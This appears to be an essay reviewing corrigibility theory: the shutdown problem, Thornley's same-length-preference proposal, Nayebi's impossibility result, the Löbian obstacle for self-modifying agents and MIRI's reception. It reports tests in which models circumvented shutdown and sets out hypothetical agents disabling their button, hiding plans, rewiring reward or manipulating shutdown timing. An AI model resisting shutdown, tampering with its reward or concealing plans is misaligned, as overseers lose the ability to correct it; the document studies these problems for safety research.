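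Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the theorem's other conditions for the sake of argument but disputes what it shows. In the theorem's setting, nobody has yet asked the agent to shut down, and a request could change how it behaves. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. A request might convince the agent that continuing risks a disaster, in which case the agent prefers P. It might also give an agent that respects people's wishes a reason to distinguish between obeying and disobeying, which violates the indifference condition.

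In the first case, the theorem still holds but now implies that the agent will seek shutdown. Whether the agent changes its mind depends on how it interprets the request, and Carey's faulty robot took a request for a mistake. Thorstad replies that defenders of the shutdown problem have to argue that agents would be that confused or unconcerned, since the theorem doesn't show it. Thorstad is right about what the theorem establishes, but an engineer who needs assurance about a particular agent still has to show that it will respond properly to a request.

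Palisade Research's shutdown tests partly fit Thorstad's distinction. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, along with Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others lowered its rate to 2%. However, shutdown would only have stopped the models from finishing a list of maths problems.

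### Preferring only among trajectories of the same length

Thornley chooses to give up Completeness. In 2024 he described this as work in progress, and in 2025 he set out the proposal in detail. Incomplete preferences are common among people. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they were indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, they would prefer mint with chips to pistachio.

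The proposal is to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent has many preferences between trajectories that end in shutdown after the same number of steps, and none between trajectories of different lengths. It doesn't prefer a long trajectory to a short one, however many facts the long one offers. The First Theorem remains true of this agent, but it applies only if the agent prefers U to P or P to U. An agent with POST has neither preference, because it shuts down at once in P and later in U.

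Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random between them. One worry is that an agent with no preference between a short life and a long one will resist shutdown at random. Thornley answers that a competent agent never faces a choice between a certain short life and a certain long one, because all its options give some probability to shutdown at every point. They differ only in how they distribute probability over the same lengths. One commenter asked whether every competent agent would then satisfy POST trivially. Thornley replied that the overlap in possible lengths concerns an agent's beliefs, whereas POST concerns its preferences, and an agent can believe that every length is possible and still prefer a long life.

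The 2025 paper proves that POST, together with some further conditions that Thornley considers simple and trainable, implies a principle he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. Suppose an agent manages someone's savings and could disable its button at a cost of 10:

| Action | Balance if shut down early | Balance if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Ordinary expected balance |
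|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 100 | 400 | 50% | 250 |
| Disable the button | 90 | 390 | 90% | 360 |

An ordinary maximiser disables the button. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ gives the two lengths the same weights in both rows, so it considers only that disabling the button lowers the balance by 10 at either length, and it leaves the button alone. It is still useful because it works to increase the balance within each length. Thornley compares its behaviour to that of a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment.

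Agents with incomplete preferences are vulnerable to money pumps, sequences of trades that leave them worse off. Someone who prefers mint ice cream with chips to plain mint, but has no preference between either and pistachio, might swap mint with chips for pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to avoid such trades, and so start to care about shutdown. Thornley answers that it could instead plan ahead and refuse the second trade. Some philosophers think it irrational to let past options influence present choices, but for an engineer it matters only that the agent can do so.

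### Obstacles that are not shutdown

Other objections concern what such an agent does besides leaving the button alone. One commenter imagined an agent that sees a person standing where it plans to build a paperclip factory and sends a drone to kill them. If the agent expects other people to bring the drone down, it has a reason to hide its plans. Learning to work around people who interfere could also teach it to avoid shutdown, since shutdown is another way people interfere.

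Thornley concedes that the agent would start building the drone if that had the highest expected value. He considers this a minor drawback as long as the agent builds it openly and without spending much on it, because people could then notice and shut the agent down. The agent would gain from secrecy only if building openly made people attack the drone while leaving the agent running, which he finds unlikely. He agrees that "we're in trouble" if training teaches the agent to like resisting shutdown for its own sake. But he expects training on POST to teach the agent to distinguish this from resisting shutdown when that has the highest expected value. He compares this to a model fine-tuned to misbehave when it sees "2024", which might also misbehave when it sees "2023" unless its training includes good behaviour on "2023".

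The reply about the drone works only if people notice in time and switch the agent off instead of merely removing the obstacle it has created, so it would not help against a plan that succeeds quickly. POST removes one motive for resisting people, and whether the agent has others depends on its remaining goals. Thornley accepts this limit, since he offers POST as a third line of defence in case engineers fail to make an agent share human goals or reliably dislike resisting shutdown.

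Another commenter asked whether the agent might build other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley agrees that this is hard to prevent. He says that an agent can copy itself exactly, and the copies will also satisfy POST, but that building a different kind of agent would require a training process and give the first agent an alignment problem of its own. He adds that it wouldn't be worthwhile for the agent to hide its attempts from the people who might shut it down.

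The coin trick that defeated utility indifference also works here in a milder form. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 80% to late shutdown and 20% to early shutdown, and values heads at 10 and tails at 0. Watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent builds an arm that shuts it down early after tails, then late shutdown means heads and early shutdown means tails, so with the weights unchanged, building the arm is worth 8. Thornley again relies on the agent having no reason to hide such a scheme.

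### Training for indifference to length

The usual training setting doesn't produce random choice, because every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that never randomises. Thornley and his co-authors therefore lower the reward whenever an agent repeats a trajectory length it chose in earlier rounds, and keep the agent from seeing or remembering those choices.

A simplified case shows why this leads to random choice. Suppose an agent plays two rounds, each with a short and a long option, and earns 1 for playing a round as well as possible at the length it chose. If it chooses the same length in both rounds, it earns only 0.9 in the second. Always choosing the long option therefore earns 1.9. An agent without memory can't alternate deliberately. If it chooses the long option with probability p, it repeats itself with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is lowest at p = 1/2, where the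 agent earns 1.95 on average.

Thornley and his co-authors reported that the method worked well on simple reinforcement learning agents. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained deep reinforcement learning agents in the same way, as Thorstad describes. Their agents moved around small grids, collected coins and could step on a button that made the game last longer. Cullen and colleagues scored them on two measures:

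- Neutrality is −Σ Pr(l) · log₂ Pr(l), summed over the possible lengths l. With two lengths, it is 1 for an agent that picks each half the time, about 0.47 for one that picks the longer game nine times in ten, and 0 for one that always picks the same.
- Usefulness is the share of the possible coins that the agent collects, given the length of its game, averaged over lengths.

The trained agents were near-optimal on both measures. But an agent with perfect Neutrality in this grid extends its game half the time, because it can choose the length with certainty. The experiment therefore tests whether training can remove a preference about length, not whether the agent will leave a shutdown button alone when it can only change the odds of shutdown. To show that it will, Thornley relies on his argument from overlapping lengths and on the proof of Neutrality+.

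Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An ordinary agent always plays the long game and collects 100, while a neutral agent plays each game half the time and averages 50.5. Both get a perfect Usefulness score, and the neutral agent's loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. How much this matters outside the grid depends on how often the people the agent serves would benefit from its running longer. Thorstad thinks they often would, and he doubts that anyone has shown the danger of agents resisting shutdown to be great enough to justify the loss.

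### When tampered reward counts as gain

Aran Nayebi proved another impossibility result in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. It concerns agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward in an environment they may see only in part. The proposition assumes three special features:

- The agent has an action, OFF, that ends everything and yields 0 from then on.
- It has an action, REWIRE, that permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant r̄, more than twice the highest genuine reward.
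- Some states are catastrophic for humans, but the reward there is positive.

Nayebi concludes that no single reward can satisfy all five of the 2015 conditions across environments of this kind. The proof has a step for each feature. Suppose the highest genuine reward is 1, r̄ is 3 and γ is 0.9. An agent that can get a reward of 1 per step forever values that future at 10, so it doesn't choose OFF. Rewiring is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, so it rewires. Finally, Nayebi adds a state that gives a reward of r̄/2 and lies beyond a catastrophic state, and concludes that the agent will go through the catastrophe to reach it.

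Only the middle step, in which the agent rewires itself, supports the proposition. The conclusion still holds because an agent that rewires itself has stopped pursuing its normal goal, which violates the last of the five 2015 conditions. The model contains no human who orders a shutdown, so the step about OFF shows only that the agent doesn't switch itself off unprompted, and none of the conditions requires it to. The step about the catastrophe conflicts with the rewiring step, since an agent that can earn r̄ immediately by rewiring itself has no reason to take a dangerous route to half as much.

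That step assumes that the agent counts rewards received after tampering as gains. Holtman's agent isn't covered, because it judges the future by its present reward function. After rewiring, the agent would have no reason to work, because every action would bring it 3, so by its present reward function that future is worth at most 10 and perhaps nothing. The agent can't gain by rewiring, but it would still rather keep running than choose OFF, so Holtman needed a separate correction for the shutdown button. If Turner is right that training need not make reward a system's goal, many trained systems fall outside the assumption too.

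Nayebi's own solution replaces the single reward with five ranked objectives: deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that the higher objectives outweigh the lower ones. For example, with weights of 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1 and a task score between −1 and 1, an agent that waits for approval scores at least 8 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, while one that acts without approval scores at most −8 + 4 + 1 = −3. An optimal agent therefore always waits, even if the human has poor judgment.

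The agent still maximises one number, the weighted sum. If it could replace that sum with a larger constant and counted the result as a gain, Nayebi's own argument about rewiring would apply to it. The scheme avoids the impossibility result because the agent's objectives reward waiting and because the scheme's proof leaves out this kind of tampering, so ranking the objectives would not be enough by itself.

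The version for repeated decisions also covers only very impatient agents. Its proof requires the margin protecting each safety objective to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights. For the objective of avoiding side effects, the margin is at most the objective's own weight, while the sum is more than four times that weight because three objectives rank above it. γ must therefore be below 1/9, so a reward two steps away counts for only about 1% as much as an immediate one. Nayebi gives a limit of 1/3, but overlooks that raising one weight means raising all those above it, and suggests clipping rewards for more patient agents.

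Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules of corrigibility. Given any computer program, one can construct an agent that breaks the rules if and only if the program eventually stops, and Alan Turing showed that no general method can predict whether a program will stop. Nayebi shows that one can efficiently check a fixed number of steps instead, but this gives no assurance about what happens afterwards.

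### What each way out gives up

None of these proposals depends on finding a mistake in the result it avoids. Each describes an agent that fails to meet one assumption, and each has a price:

| Assumption denied | Agent that denies it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | One with preferences only between same-length trajectories | It forgoes the benefits of a longer life |
| Option Set Independence | Armstrong's indifferent agent, whose correcting term varies with its options | It has no reason to keep the button working |
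| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | One trained to dislike tampering | The dislike may be too narrow or too weak |
| Patience | One trained with heavy discounting | It does little that takes time |
| Tampered reward counts as gain | Holtman's agent | It needs a further correction to accept shutdown |

Thornley notes in a footnote that nobody can be more confident that an agent will leave its button alone than that it violates at least one of the conditions. We can find the violation in a designed agent by looking at its design, but for a trained network we need evidence about behaviour, such as how evenly the agents in the grid chose between long and short games. A language model working for days on open-ended tasks faces far more kinds of choice than those agents did, and a preference about shutdown might appear in only a few of them.

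## Can an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does?

One of the five conditions in the shutdown problem was that an agent should build only successors that also obey shutdown commands. Other safety properties must also carry over when an agent rewrites its code or builds another machine, or they stop protecting people. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked when an agent would approve of a successor built to its own design. They called a design "tiling" if its agents would approve, because the same pattern then repeats from one agent to the next. They found that the obvious design for agents that act only on proofs doesn't tile.

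### A machine that acts only on proofs

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference. A proof in the system is a finite series of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a computer can check it. Suppose T is a formal system that includes basic arithmetic.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent knows the laws of its environment completely and has a goal G that is either achieved or not. It performs an action b only after proving in the system T that if it performs b, G will be achieved. Suppose the ward machine from the first section works like this, and its goal is never to release a wrong dose. Engineers offer it an upgrade that uses the same system T and the same rule but finds proofs a hundred times as fast. Installing the upgrade is an action, so the old machine must first prove that the upgrade will never release a wrong dose.

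It can't work through every decision the upgrade will ever make. If it could, it wouldn't need the upgrade. It would like to argue that the upgrade releases a dose only after proving that this is safe, and that whatever T proves is true. Write □φ for "there is a proof of φ in T", where φ is any statement, and let b now stand for "the upgrade performs action b". The argument runs into trouble as follows:

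1. From the upgrade's code, the old machine proves that b → □(b → G).
2. It wants to conclude that b → G.
3. To get there, it needs the premise □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action the upgrade might take.
4. Löb's theorem is that T proves □φ → φ only if T already proves φ.
5. The old machine can therefore prove the premise for an action only if T already proves b → G for that action.

So the old machine has to find a separate proof for each action the upgrade might take, which is the work it was meant to hand over. This is the Löbian obstacle. It arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the old machine, or the same machine at a later time, so it doesn't depend on the successor's speed.

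The old machine also can't prove that the upgrade will never find a proof that a harmful release is safe. Both machines reason in the same formal system, T. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a proof that T fails to prove even one statement would also prove that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

### Why Löb's theorem holds

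Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. The idea behind the proof resembles a paradox about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then pigs can fly." Suppose the sentence is true. Then if it is true, pigs can fly, and we supposed it is true, so pigs can fly. This shows that if the sentence is true, pigs can fly. That is the sentence itself, so it is true, and pigs can fly.

Formal systems escape this paradox because they can't express the truth of their own sentences. They can express provability, however, because a proof is a finite string of symbols and arithmetic can encode such strings as numbers. Gödel's methods let us construct, for any statement P, a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", or □L → P. The proof of Löb's theorem also uses three facts about T:

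- If T proves A, then T proves □A, because checking a proof is a finite calculation.
- T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B, because one can join the two proofs.
- T proves that □A implies □□A, because T can carry out the reasoning behind the first fact.

Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → P), by the construction of L.
2. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 1 and the first two facts.
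3. □L → □P, from line 2 and the third fact.
4. □L → P, from line 3 and the supposition that □P → P.
5. L, because line 4 is equivalent to L.
6. □L, from line 5 and the first fact.
7. P, from lines 4 and 6.

By Löb's theorem, a formal system T that proves "if T proves that pigs can fly, then pigs can fly" also proves that pigs can fly. If T proved □φ → φ for every φ, where □φ means "T proves φ", it would therefore prove every falsehood. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows when φ is 0 = 1. The statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, so T can prove that claim only if it also proves 0 = 1.

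Real machines have limited time and memory, but this doesn't remove the difficulty, since a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of bounded length. The theorem can also help machines to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that each player is a program that can read the other's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, then each program finds a proof that the other does, and so both cooperate. This is □P → P, where P is the statement "both cooperate", and T can prove this from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, T proves P, so both programs find their proofs and cooperate. The programs don't need to be identical. The step that ruins the ward machine's argument is harmless here because the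 programs' rule makes □P → P true.

### Trust that runs out

Löb's theorem prevents a system from proving its own soundness (that everything it proves is true), but a stronger system can prove the soundness of a weaker one. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. T₁ consists of T₀ and, for every φ, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. A ward machine that starts with T₃ can have three successors:

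1. The machine with T₃ can prove that T₂ is sound, so it can approve a successor that uses T₂.
2. That successor can prove that T₁ is sound, and approves one that uses T₁.
3. The next approves one that uses T₀.
4. The machine with T₀ can prove no system of this series sound, so it can't approve a successor on general grounds.

Each machine is also a weaker reasoner than the one that built it. T₃ proves that T₂ is consistent and T₂ does not, so the machine that uses T₃ can take an action whose safety depends on that fact, but its successor, which uses T₂, cannot. An agent meant to improve itself would instead lose mathematical ability each time it built a successor.

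Delaying the choice of a starting number doesn't help for long. The systems T₀, T₁, T₂, … can be combined into one that proves the soundness of each of them but not its own. A machine that uses the combined system can approve a successor that uses Tₙ for any n, but once it has chosen n, only n more handovers remain.

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked experts to review some of MIRI's papers, and one reviewer suggested simply picking a very large n. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that finite schemes help in a sense, but that MIRI wasn't refusing to pick a big number for literal arithmetical agents it wanted to run. He said the best existing models of abstract reasoning couldn't handle reasoning about themselves, and he regarded the obstacle as a symptom that might show what was missing. Soares thus conceded the engineering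 point. If anyone did build the ward machine, a starting number of a billion would not run out during the machine's lifetime, though each successor would still be slightly weaker than the last.

### Too much trust

A machine with complete trust in its successors can put off a task forever. Suppose that T did prove its own soundness, and that the ward machine has to flush its pipes at least once, on any day it likes. It may wait whenever it can prove that the flush will still happen. Today's machine reasons that tomorrow's machine will act only on a proof that the flush happens then or later. Tomorrow's machine will have at least one acceptable action, since it can flush the pipes at once. Because T proves its own soundness, today's machine can conclude that tomorrow's proof will be true and the flush will happen, so it may wait. Tomorrow's machine reasons the same way, as does every later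 one, and the pipes are never flushed.

MIRI's researchers call this the procrastination paradox. Each machine has proved something false, as Löb's theorem would lead us to expect of a system that proves its own soundness. A good repair must therefore let the machine trust its successor enough to approve the upgrade, but not so much that it puts off its work forever.

Benya Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism achieves this for some goals. It adds to the formal system a symbol κ for a whole number that the axioms leave unspecified. Call the result Tκ. Its new axioms state that if Tκ proves something about κ, and κ is greater than 0, then the same thing is true of κ − 1. The ward machine now acts only if it can prove that no wrong dose will leave it in the next κ days, counting today. It can approve an upgrade that starts work tomorrow and follows the same rule:

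1. The upgrade will act only on a proof that no wrong dose leaves in its first κ days.
2. By the new axioms, if κ is greater than 0, no wrong dose leaves in its first κ − 1 days.
3. The old machine checks today's actions itself.
4. One safe day and κ − 1 safe days make κ safe days. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.

The old machine meets exactly the standard required of it, so the design tiles. The proof works for any value of κ, so it covers any number of days.

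This works only for goals in which today's check makes up for the lost day. Suppose the machine's task is to restock the ward once, and it acts on proofs of "if κ is greater than 0, the ward gets restocked". The upgrade's proof of this statement lets the old machine derive only "if κ is greater than 1, the ward gets restocked". That is weaker than the statement it needs, so it can't hand over the task. The same loss prevents procrastination, because a machine that can't count on tomorrow's machine to flush the pipes has to flush them itself.

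### Probabilities instead of proofs

Certainty causes the trouble in Löb's theorem, so another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and another colleague proved that there is a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P itself, and that meets the following condition. If P(φ) lies strictly between two numbers a and b, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b".

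A sentence designed to cause trouble shows how it works. Let S be "the probability of S is less than 1".

- If P(S) were less than 1, P would have to assign probability 1 to the sentence "P(S) is less than 1". But that sentence is S, which gives a contradiction.
- So P(S) is 1, and S is false.
- P is certain that P(S) is greater than 0.9, greater than 0.999, and greater than any other number below 1 that one cares to name. It is also certain of S, that P(S) is less than 1.

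P's description of itself is therefore inaccurate, but by less than any positive amount. That error is small enough to accept in exchange for a system that can describe its own beliefs. A larger drawback is that the proof shows that P exists without giving any way to compute it.

Logical induction, which MIRI researchers developed in 2016, is a computable method for assigning probabilities to logical statements. It addresses a limitation of ordinary probability theory, which assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. The digits of π follow from its definition, so a consistent probability distribution has to give the statement "the trillion-trillionth digit of π is a 5" a probability of 0 or 1, although a sensible person who can't calculate that digit would say one in ten.

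Soares explains that attempts to combine two earlier MIRI methods led to logical induction. One method kept probabilities consistent with logical relations, so the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never added up to more than 1. The other learned from patterns, so after processing many digits of π it gave a distant digit the same chance of being a 5 as a 3. The simple versions of the two were incompatible.

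A logical inductor works like a market. Each day it sets prices between 0 and 1 for sentences, and a share in a sentence pays 1 if it turns out to be true. No trader that uses an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the price of "this digit is a 5" stayed at 0.3 for digit after digit, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling, so the prices have to move towards 0.1.

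This condition also gives the inductor a form of self-trust. Roughly, given that its probability for φ on some later day will be above p, its current probability for φ is at least about p. Trust in a later self with more computing time is close to what the ward machine needed. The inductor also comes to expect that no Peano arithmetic proof up to a given length, even a very great one, will reach a contradiction. Its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent stays below 1, so it never reaches the certainty that Gödel ruled out.

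Logical induction gives up certainty and speed. Its guarantees hold in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, and the known algorithm is far too slow for interesting problems. Soares said of the earlier work that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms, and that even a doubly exponential running time counted as progress because the existing ideals of induction were uncomputable. The theory also describes only beliefs, so an inductor that trusts its later probabilities still has no rule for choosing actions, let alone for deciding whether to build a successor.

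### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues address decisions directly. They sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, and study several versions of updateless decision theory. An ordinary maximiser already has some reason to trust its later self. The later self has the same utility function and more information, so Good's theorem on free information favours leaving the choice to it. The theorem assumes that the later self updates its beliefs correctly. This assumption corresponds to the soundness of T, but the agent doesn't have to prove that it holds.

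A different problem arises when other agents react to what an agent would do. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent 10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950. After tails, an ordinary maximiser refuses because paying would only lose it 100. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would choose a successor that pays, so its own design doesn't tile.

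An updateless agent evaluates whole policies using the probabilities it held before it observed anything. It pays after tails because it judges paying to be the best policy. Its earlier and later selves agree, so it lacks this reason to rewrite itself. However, in some situations it acts on its original probabilities even though it now knows better, so how well it does depends heavily on whether those probabilities were reasonable.

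### Must a machine act on proofs?

Critics first attacked the assumption that machines will act on proofs. In a 2013 forum discussion, a graduate student who had worked on verifying programs noted that humans predict their own future behaviour reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem, and said he had seen no argument for why AI should be different. He also complained that the case for studying the obstacle was very abstract, and that every concrete example he could think of counted against it.

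A researcher working on the obstacle agreed that ordinary human reasoning avoids it, but he doubted that such reasoning is reliable enough for a machine that rewrites itself many times. He asked the critic to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. He argued that the emulation would either end up with very different values or see the danger and make far fewer changes.

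The arithmetic supports him if the mistakes are independent and permanent. With a billion changes and a one in a million chance that each one corrupts the agent's values, the agent should expect a thousand corruptions. For a 99% chance of no corruptions, the risk per change has to be about one in a hundred billion. Formal proof was the only method he knew that might achieve this. But the calculation is very different if later versions can notice and repair earlier mistakes, or if most changes, such as a faster way of sorting a list, can't affect values at all.

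His defence depended on a forecast that a safe self-improving AI would use something very like formal proof for most changes to itself. He admitted that he couldn't describe a real self-rewriting AI that would run into the obstacle, because nobody could describe any such AI in enough detail. By 2016 Soares was defending the work on other grounds. He thought practical advanced AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, but MIRI used it because mathematicians already had good tools for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7".

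One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers expected agents to be heuristic reasoners that use logic when it is useful. Another thought that reflection is probably not an issue for agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence humans use. Soares agreed with most of the second reviewer's view, but objected that a heuristic approximating a method that doesn't work probably won't work well either, and that self-referential constructions also cause trouble outside logic. The sentence S supports his point about self-reference, but the error it forced on P was smaller than any positive number, which shows how mild the trouble can be. Showing that heuristic agents have a serious problem would require a case in which self-reference does them real damage.

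### Programs that check programs

The graduate student's second argument came from his own field. Alan Turing's result about whether programs stop, and later ones like it, imply that no method can decide every interesting question about every program. Yet engineers routinely prove facts about programs by approximating. For example, they sort all of a program's possible situations into finitely many groups, and draw an arrow from one group to another if any member of the first could lead to any member of the second. A computer can check the whole diagram. If no path leads to a bad group, the program is safe; otherwise the check is inconclusive.

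He proposed that a self-modifying AI could do the same. It would choose upgrades that are easy to check and accept one only if it came with a proof of safety. It would miss some safe upgrades that have no proof, but he didn't think that mattered much.

The reply was that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff already start from this proposal, in which the AI accepts only upgrades with a proof of safety. The obstacle arises when we ask why that rule is safe, not because some safe upgrades lack proofs. We would argue that every accepted upgrade has a proof of safety and that what has a proof is true. The AI can't use that argument about a successor that follows the same rule. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" avoids the limit in Turing's result, but not the related one in Löb's theorem.

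The two sides were thinking of different kinds of checking. An engineer can prove that a loop ends by showing that a counter falls by one each time round. But suppose that the first AI builds a second, which builds a third, and so on to the millionth. No one can check the details of the millionth design at the start, because the AI that will design it doesn't exist yet. We would like to argue that the millionth is safe because the one before it builds only safe successors, and so on back to the first. The first AI has to be able to reason this way too, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to that.

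Another participant in the discussion described a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box. The box also contains a button that kills a puppy, and a safety module vetoes any action that might press it. If the robot is allowed to rewrite its own code, the module would presumably accept a faster sorting routine, since it can check the new routine's behaviour directly and then remains in place to check everything else. Many improvements are like this one. The obstacle affects changes to the module itself and the creation of new machines that the module won't supervise.

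One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had a similar idea, in which an agent improves some of its components as long as they keep certain fairly weak properties. Soares answered only that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it doesn't help. A modular approach doesn't solve MIRI's problem, which was to understand an agent that can approve changes to all of its reasoning. But engineers who want a safe machine could decide never to let it replace its checker.

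### Is the definition of trust too strong?

A later forum post accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion. It argued that any agent that acts on proofs already assumes, without being able to prove it, that its formal system describes the world correctly. This assumption is about how the symbols relate to the things they stand for, so it isn't part of the system. If the agent relies on it for its own proofs, it should also rely on it for proofs in the same system from any other source. The agent could therefore delegate the search for proofs to a more powerful machine, and the obstacle would disappear.

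A critic replied in the comments that one could carry out the proposal in two ways. One can add the assumption that T is sound as an axiom, but the agent then uses a stronger system, which proves that T is sound but can't prove its own soundness, as in the chain that began with T₀. Or one can leave the agent's reasoning as it was, in which case Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's proof still applies. He kept asking which agent the author had in mind that would behave differently.

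The author's argument does work for one kind of delegation. Suppose the ward machine asks a faster machine for a proof of φ, the statement that a release is safe, then checks the proof line by line and acts. Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because the ward machine now has a proof of φ in T. The obstacle arises when the faster machine acts by itself and the ward machine has to approve in advance whatever it will prove. The ward machine then needs the conditional "if T proves φ, then φ" for statements that nobody has proved yet. Checking each proof as it arrives preserves safety, but it limits the pace to the ward machine's checking speed, and the ward machine can never be retired.

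The author and the critic also disagreed about what trust means. The critic defined it as willingness to rely on another agent for critical tasks. By this definition, an agent of the simple kind doesn't trust an exact copy of itself. The author thought this showed that the definition was wrong, because people trust themselves, and an agent that doesn't would waste time second-guessing its own actions. The critic thought the agent was flawed instead. The author treated whether the second machine will do what it has promised as a separate problem and set it aside.

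The critic has the stronger argument, because the definition captures what we want to know. A hospital considering an upgrade cares about what the upgrade will do, and proving theorems is only a way to find that out. If a weaker definition counts the old machine as trusting the upgrade, but the machine's rule still forbids installing it, the hospital has gained nothing. The author is right that every reasoner relies on something it can't prove, but this only describes the difficulty.

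### A good model of which machines?

Others in the 2013 discussions asked whether the model resembles the AI that people will build. One participant wrote that an economist who had never looked at data on real politics could study political dynamics with mathematical models and learn nothing about politics in practice. He would accept a model that was only roughly right, but he wanted to see a promising AI research programme to which it applied.

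Defenders of the theorem replied that it proved an impossibility for a broad class of agents, and that nobody knew of any agent without the problem. On this view, the proof's limited scope makes the theorem less relevant, but the problem is still real. Someone has to explain how reasoners can sensibly rely on themselves, and nobody could do it using mathematical logic, the strongest general framework for reasoning available.

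"No known agent" must mean no agent with a precise mathematical description and a proof that it trusts itself appropriately, since humans rely on themselves every day. In that sense, the claim was fair in 2013. But it concerns what theorists had described, and engineers could build a machine that violates one of the proof's conditions without having a theory of why it works.

The objector replied roughly that either AI systems will never need a solution, or the people who build them will find one because the systems won't work without it. The defender answered that people might build powerful AI without understanding how it reasons. For example, they could have developed neural networks by trial and error without knowing what a proof or a probability is, but those concepts still help us predict what very powerful networks will do. He guessed that building powerful agents would require a good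 understanding of reasoning, but he didn't base his argument on that guess.

Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment is the best evidence of what informed outsiders thought of the work. MIRI chose five of its recent results for review. Four concerned probabilities for logical statements, including logical induction, and one concerned reflection, in which a system reasons about computations like its own. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, and eight external academics reviewed the papers. An Open Philanthropy staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and its relevance to safety.

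The advisers generally didn't think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from advanced AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative". It had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. That prediction makes the reviews weaker evidence about the work's quality, but it gives no reason to think the work was good.

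The external reviewer of Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper on reflection thought it was technically impressive, but noted that it used self-updating programs as motivation without working through a concrete example. Another reviewer doubted that the reflection problem will matter in practice, but wrote that anyone who thinks the answer is obvious has probably not engaged with the argument.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations", instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. Its reasons included that it could be wrong about the research, that few others were working on the risks, and that MIRI had helped draw attention to the alignment problem early on. It also noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with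 $3.75 million over three years.

Soares traced most of the disagreement to two judgments that no theorem settles. Compared with the advisers, he thought it would be harder to align an AI system whose reasoning nobody understands in a principled way, and easier for basic research to change which kind of powerful AI comes first. He didn't dispute that, by default, people would lack that understanding of the first systems smarter than humans.

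## Where do errors turn up when proofs are checked by machine?

The disputes over the four sets of theorems have been about definitions, assumptions and interpretations. But these are well-known results whose proofs have held up, so they can't show how often proofs fail. Better evidence comes from fields where researchers looked for errors and recorded where they occurred, including in work whose proofs a computer had checked line by line.

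### What the checker checks

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematics. A user writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement. Many users build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that the Lean community reviews. The kernel can't check whether the definitions and the statement express what the user meant.

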